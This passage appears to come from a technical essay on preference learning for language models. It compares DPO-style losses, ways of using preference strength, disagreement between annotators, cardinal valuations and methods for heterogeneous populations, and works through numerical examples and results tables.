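Grades do help with this kind of cycle. If everyone values their first choice at 2, their second at 1 and their third at 0, all three responses have an average value of 1, so the gaps between them should be zero. Accurate grades give the same gaps. Between A and B, for example, two groups prefer A by 1 and the third prefers B by 2, so the average is zero. In the original cycle, every vote is "much better". If that grade counts as 3, the average for each pair is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.2, and the averages sum to 3.6 round the loop. They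 would sum to zero if the grades measured differences in value. With grades on all three pairs, a researcher could therefore tell whether a cycle came from disagreement between consistent people or from preferences, or grades, that do not fit any single scale of value.

### A mild majority and a determined minority

Disagreement causes problems even without a cycle. Suppose that 60 per cent of annotators prefer A with a strength of 1 and 40 per cent prefer B with a strength of 4. The table shows the population optimum for several losses that use these strengths.

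| Loss | Gap of A over B |
|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 0.41 |
| Offset equal to the winner's strength | 0.35 |
| Soft targets, σ(1) and σ(4) | −0.22 |
| Ordinal likelihood, boundaries halfway between grades | −0.53 |
| Weights of 1 and 4 | −0.98 |
| Regression | −1.00 |

The first two losses favour A and the other four favour B. So some uses of strength change which response wins, rather than only refining the estimate, although every model in the table still gives each response a single number.

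The offset can't reverse the majority here because each vote has a limited force. At d = 0, a vote with margin m pushes the gap towards its winner with a force of σ(m), which is always below 1. The 60 per cent push upwards with a force of 0.6 × σ(1) = 0.44, while the 40 per cent push downwards with a force of less than 0.40, even if they regard A as catastrophic, so the optimum is above zero.

That result depends on where the scale starts. Llama 2's developers tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for their four grades, according to Afsharrad and colleagues, so the weakest preference had no margin. If both groups' margins in the example fall by 1, to 0 and 3, they still differ by 3, but the reward gap moves from 0.35 to −0.48 and B wins. In general, a minority with a large enough margin can win only if σ(m), where m is the majority's margin, is less than the ratio of the minority's share to the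 majority's. If margins are never negative, σ(m) is at least one half, so a majority of two thirds or more always wins.

With soft targets, each vote's force is also below 1, but mild votes have much less force than strong ones. At d = 0, the majority's force is 0.6 × (0.73 − 0.5) = 0.14 and the minority's is 0.4 × (0.98 − 0.5) = 0.19.

Signed offsets behave differently from the one in the table. In the rating method of Viano and colleagues, both groups' votes share a single rating gap. If that gap is the average strength, −1, and β₁ = β, the optimum is 0.41 − 1 = −0.59. The rating gap, which already combines everyone's strengths, reverses the majority preference.

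### Average reward from binary votes

The right answer depends on the aim. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that a single policy serves a mixed population best when it maximises the average reward across user types. By that standard, if the strengths are true reward differences, the gap should be −1, and only regression gives exactly that value.

However, plain DPO would not always favour A. The value of 0.41 assumes that people always vote for the response they prefer. If they vote with Bradley–Terry noise instead, the first group chooses A 73 per cent of the time and the second group 2 per cent, which gives A 44.6 per cent of all votes. Plain DPO then reaches −0.22, the same as soft targets. The majority's mistaken votes reflect its mild preference, but the logistic curve compresses the minority's preference so much that the gap is still far from −1.

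*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that binary votes can in principle recover the average reward across user types exactly. The method requires one judgement from every type of user on each pair, and trains only on pairs where all of them agree. Because σ(t)/σ(−t) = exp(t), each type's odds of choosing A over B are the exponential of its reward gap. The odds of everyone choosing A rather than everyone choosing B are the product of these individual odds, so their logarithm is the sum of the individual reward gaps.

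If two types of user have gaps of 1 and −4, both choose A in 1.3 per cent of cases and both choose B in 26.4 per cent. The logarithm of the ratio of the first percentage to the second is −3, and dividing by two gives the correct average gap, −1.5.

The method relies on every type having the same amount of Bradley–Terry noise, and it discards 72 per cent of the pairs in this example. With ten types that are all nearly indifferent, only about one pair in 500 would get a unanimous vote. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that no direct loss of this kind can be both consistent and data-efficient.

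### Whether one person's 4 is another person's 4

The reversal in favour of B depends on both groups reporting strength in the same units. If a 4 from the minority corresponds to less than 1.5 on the majority's scale, A wins under both weighting and regression. The study of aesthetic judgements showed that annotators do not reliably share units.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, propose money as a common unit. They ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another, reasoning that $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas grades on a rating scale have no such ratio. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 valuations and reported that a valuation took 6 to 10 per cent longer than an ordinary comparison.

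Expressing preference strength in money makes one annotator's answers more comparable across prompts, but not necessarily comparable with another annotator's. A richer annotator may offer more for the same improvement, and nobody in this study paid what they offered. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each annotator's valuations by that annotator's standard deviation. They justify this with a theorem showing that multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves the preferences it represents unchanged.

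The theorem holds for one person's preferences, but it does not cover a sum over several people. Suppose the minority's grades in the 60/40 example vary four times as much as the majority's across all the pairs they judge. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the 4 into a 1, and the average changes from −1 to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so A wins. This is the right correction if the minority habitually exaggerates. If its members really care more about the outcomes, or judged prompts with more at stake, the division removes the information the grades were supposed to provide.

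Comparisons and valuations alone are not enough to choose between these interpretations. A developer can choose openly, for instance by giving everyone equal total influence, but that is a decision about fairness and does not measure how strongly people feel.

### Trade-offs between prompts

Whitfill and Slocum avoid this problem in their main theorem by considering only one set of preferences, the developer's. They prove that no algorithm trained on ordinal comparisons can always choose the model that the developer likes best. The proof uses two models, one better on a first prompt, perhaps a medical question, and the other better on a second, perhaps a question of style. Two developers can agree on which response is better for each prompt and still disagree on which prompt matters more. Their comparison data are identical, so any algorithm chooses the same model for both, and one developer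 doesn't get the model they prefer.

This argument requires that the labels be free of noise, that the algorithm work for every possible preference, and that the set of available models force a choice between the two improvements. If training could produce a model that was best on both prompts, there would be no trade-off. Whitfill and Slocum report that during a DPO run the loss on 27 of 100 validation examples ended higher than it started, which they take as evidence of trade-offs. Some of those increases could be ordinary failures to generalise.

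They also apply the theorem to ODPO, because they describe it as taking preference strength from a reward model trained on ordinal comparisons. But one ODPO experiment used human ratings of summaries, and the theorem doesn't cover that version.

The proposed remedy, cardinal DPO (CDPO), uses regression to fit the gap d to the amount people would pay to get one response instead of the other. Maximising the resulting reward provably gives the best available model if payments are known for every pair of responses and the money scale is accurate.

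Whitfill and Slocum tested the argument directly in a small experiment. They asked annotators to judge pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that each annotator could say which model was better overall. Across 401 cases, CDPO matched the annotator's choice 90.3 per cent of the time and DPO 83.3 per cent. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7 and 33.3 per cent. The two methods agreed in 88 per cent of cases, so counting wins is usually enough. The results are still good evidence that one person's valuations help to settle trade-offs between prompts, though the experiment involved no comparisons between people.

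In a simulation with UltraFeedback responses, CDPO's average reward was 50 per cent higher than DPO's. A reward model supplied both the exact strengths and the final scores, so this gain is close to the most that strength information could achieve. CDPO's advantage was smaller with the human valuations.

| Measure | DPO (%) | CDPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1 | 51.6 |
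| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| The same, only substantive differences | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| The same, only differences in style | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8 | 5.9 |

CDPO gains on important pairs and loses on style, which fits the theory. But both methods are close to chance on important pairs. The Arena-Hard result is about ten more wins in 500 prompts, which could be luck.

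### How much noise reveals

The usual reply to such theorems is that real labels are noisy and Bradley–Terry infers preference strength from the noise. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) examine this reply in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. They treat a language model as a set of learned strategies plus a rule that assigns queries to strategies. The rule can't distinguish all queries, so one strategy has to serve many of them. They assume a single true utility and no disagreement between people.

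In a numerical version of their example, three queries look the same to the model, so it must use one strategy for all of them.

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

C has the highest total but never comes first. A beats C on two queries out of three and also wins the Borda count, a voting rule that adds up ranks. Standard RLHF is equivalent to this rule. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any algorithm that trains on noiseless comparisons, there is a utility function for which the trained model is worse than the best available model by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst case, so it doesn't show how much a typical developer loses.

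Zhao and colleagues accept that noise can reveal preference strength if choices follow Bradley–Terry with the true utility as the reward. They doubt that real noise is so informative, and add that the developer has to know beforehand how noise relates to strength. They also prove a similar limit for another kind of noise, in which A beats C with probability u_A/(u_A + u_C). Utilities of 0.9 and 0.3 then give the same 75 per cent as utilities of 0.09 and 0.03, so the developer cannot tell from the votes how much is at stake on each query.

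*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) partly removes the need for prior knowledge by replacing the logistic curve with an increasing curve of unknown shape. But it still assumes that choices depend on the difference between true rewards, with the same noise on every prompt. The ratio model violates the first assumption because its choices depend on differences between the logarithms of the utilities. A flexible curve would therefore fit the votes but recover the wrong quantity.

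Zhao and colleagues suggest telling annotators to declare a tie unless one response is significantly better. Suppose the annotators in the table's example declare a tie whenever two utilities differ by less than 0.2. A and C then tie on the first two queries, and C wins the third. Without ties, plain DPO's gap for C over A is −0.69. With ties, DPO-D at ν = 1 has a gap of 1.39, so it ranks C above A. The ties show that C's two losses were slight. They work less well if no single threshold separates important differences from unimportant ones.

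Another suggestion is to add a few numerical scores. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting theorem in which the loss is limited to a constant factor if the number of scores is proportional to the squared logarithm of the number of candidates. That theorem concerns ordinary elections, whereas their model must also sort queries into groups, so the guarantee may not fully apply.

### What a third answer or a second vote reveals

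Ordinary data also doesn't reveal whether annotators disagree or simply don't care. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an even split between A and B can come from people who choose at random each time, from two camps with fixed opposite views, or from people who think neither is better and toss a coin because they have to choose. One forced vote from each anonymous person gives the same data in all three cases.

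Chidambaram and colleagues prove a similar result with a linear reward, in which each person gives their own weights to known features of a response. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite set, the population splits evenly on every pair, as it would if nobody had any preference. Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that annotators should pick the best of three responses, which they call a "ternary" choice. Guo and colleagues instead use "ternary preferences" to mean wins, losses and ties.

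This example compares the kinds of answer in two populations. In the polarised population, half prefer A to B by 4 and half prefer B to A by 4, while everyone values a third response, M, halfway between A and B. In the indifferent population, everyone values all three responses equally. Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model or its three-way extension, or the Rao–Kupper model with ν = 3 when ties are allowed.

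| What annotators provide | Indifferent population | Polarised population |
|---|---|---|
| One vote between A and B | A wins 50% | A wins 50% |
| Two votes from the same person | agree 50% | agree 96% |
| A vote with a tie option | tie 50% | tie 5% |
| The best of A, B and M | M wins 33% | M wins 12% |

All three richer kinds of answer separate the two populations. The econometric theorem that Chidambaram and colleagues use goes further, stating that with unlimited users, one choice among three from each, and enough variety in the responses, the data determine the whole distribution of weights. However, it assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that everyone's choices have the same logistic noise. Without the assumption of equal noise, a person with large weights can't be distinguished from one with ordinary weights who chooses more carefully, so comparing people still depends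 on an assumption about noise.

Saravanan and colleagues prove, without relying on the logistic curve, that lasting disagreement can be measured by taking the rate at which different people disagree and subtracting the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier vote. In the 60/40 example, two different people disagree 48 per cent of the time. If the camps are fixed, nobody contradicts themselves and the difference is 48 points. If everyone chooses A with a probability of 0.6, each person also contradicts themselves 48 per cent of the time and the difference is zero. A tie or "no preference" option separately measures how many people have no winner to report, and a full account of preferences needs both repeated votes and ties.

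The proof assumes that, given a person's views, their second vote is independent of their first. But people who remember their first answer may repeat it, and a misunderstanding that persists across both votes would count as lasting disagreement.

The method needs far more votes than preference datasets contain. In their main simulation, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 ordinary votes per question and up to 64 of each richer kind. With the differences they simulated, their formal guarantee for one question at 95 per cent confidence would require about 36,000 ordinary votes and 9,000 repeated ones, although such bounds usually overstate the number needed. They tested the method only on synthetic data.

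*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice (2026)* treats the choice of comparison format, instructions and candidate responses as "ballot design". Changing the ballot alone does not solve the problem. DPO-RK fitted to the polarised population with a tie option would still settle at a gap of zero and predict 50 per cent ties instead of 5. A scalar model fitted to three-way choices does worse. Because M so rarely wins, the model has to give it a reward 1.33 below the other two, although M has the same average value and ties with each of them in pairwise votes. The policy would then learn to avoid the compromise.

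Using the extra information therefore requires more than one reward scale. Chidambaram and colleagues propose EM-DPO, which trains a separate policy for each hidden type of annotator. It first estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each type, based on how well each policy fits that annotator's choices. It then retrains every policy with DPO, weighting each annotator's data by those probabilities, and repeats both steps. A user whose type is known can use the policy trained for that type.

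If one policy has to serve everyone, their second algorithm looks for the policy that minimises the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the reward it loses compared with having its own policy. In the 60/40 example, ignoring the KL penalty, that policy answers A 20 per cent of the time and B 80 per cent, which gives both groups a regret of 0.8. The result still depends on the groups' preference strengths, 1 and 4, but no longer on their sizes.
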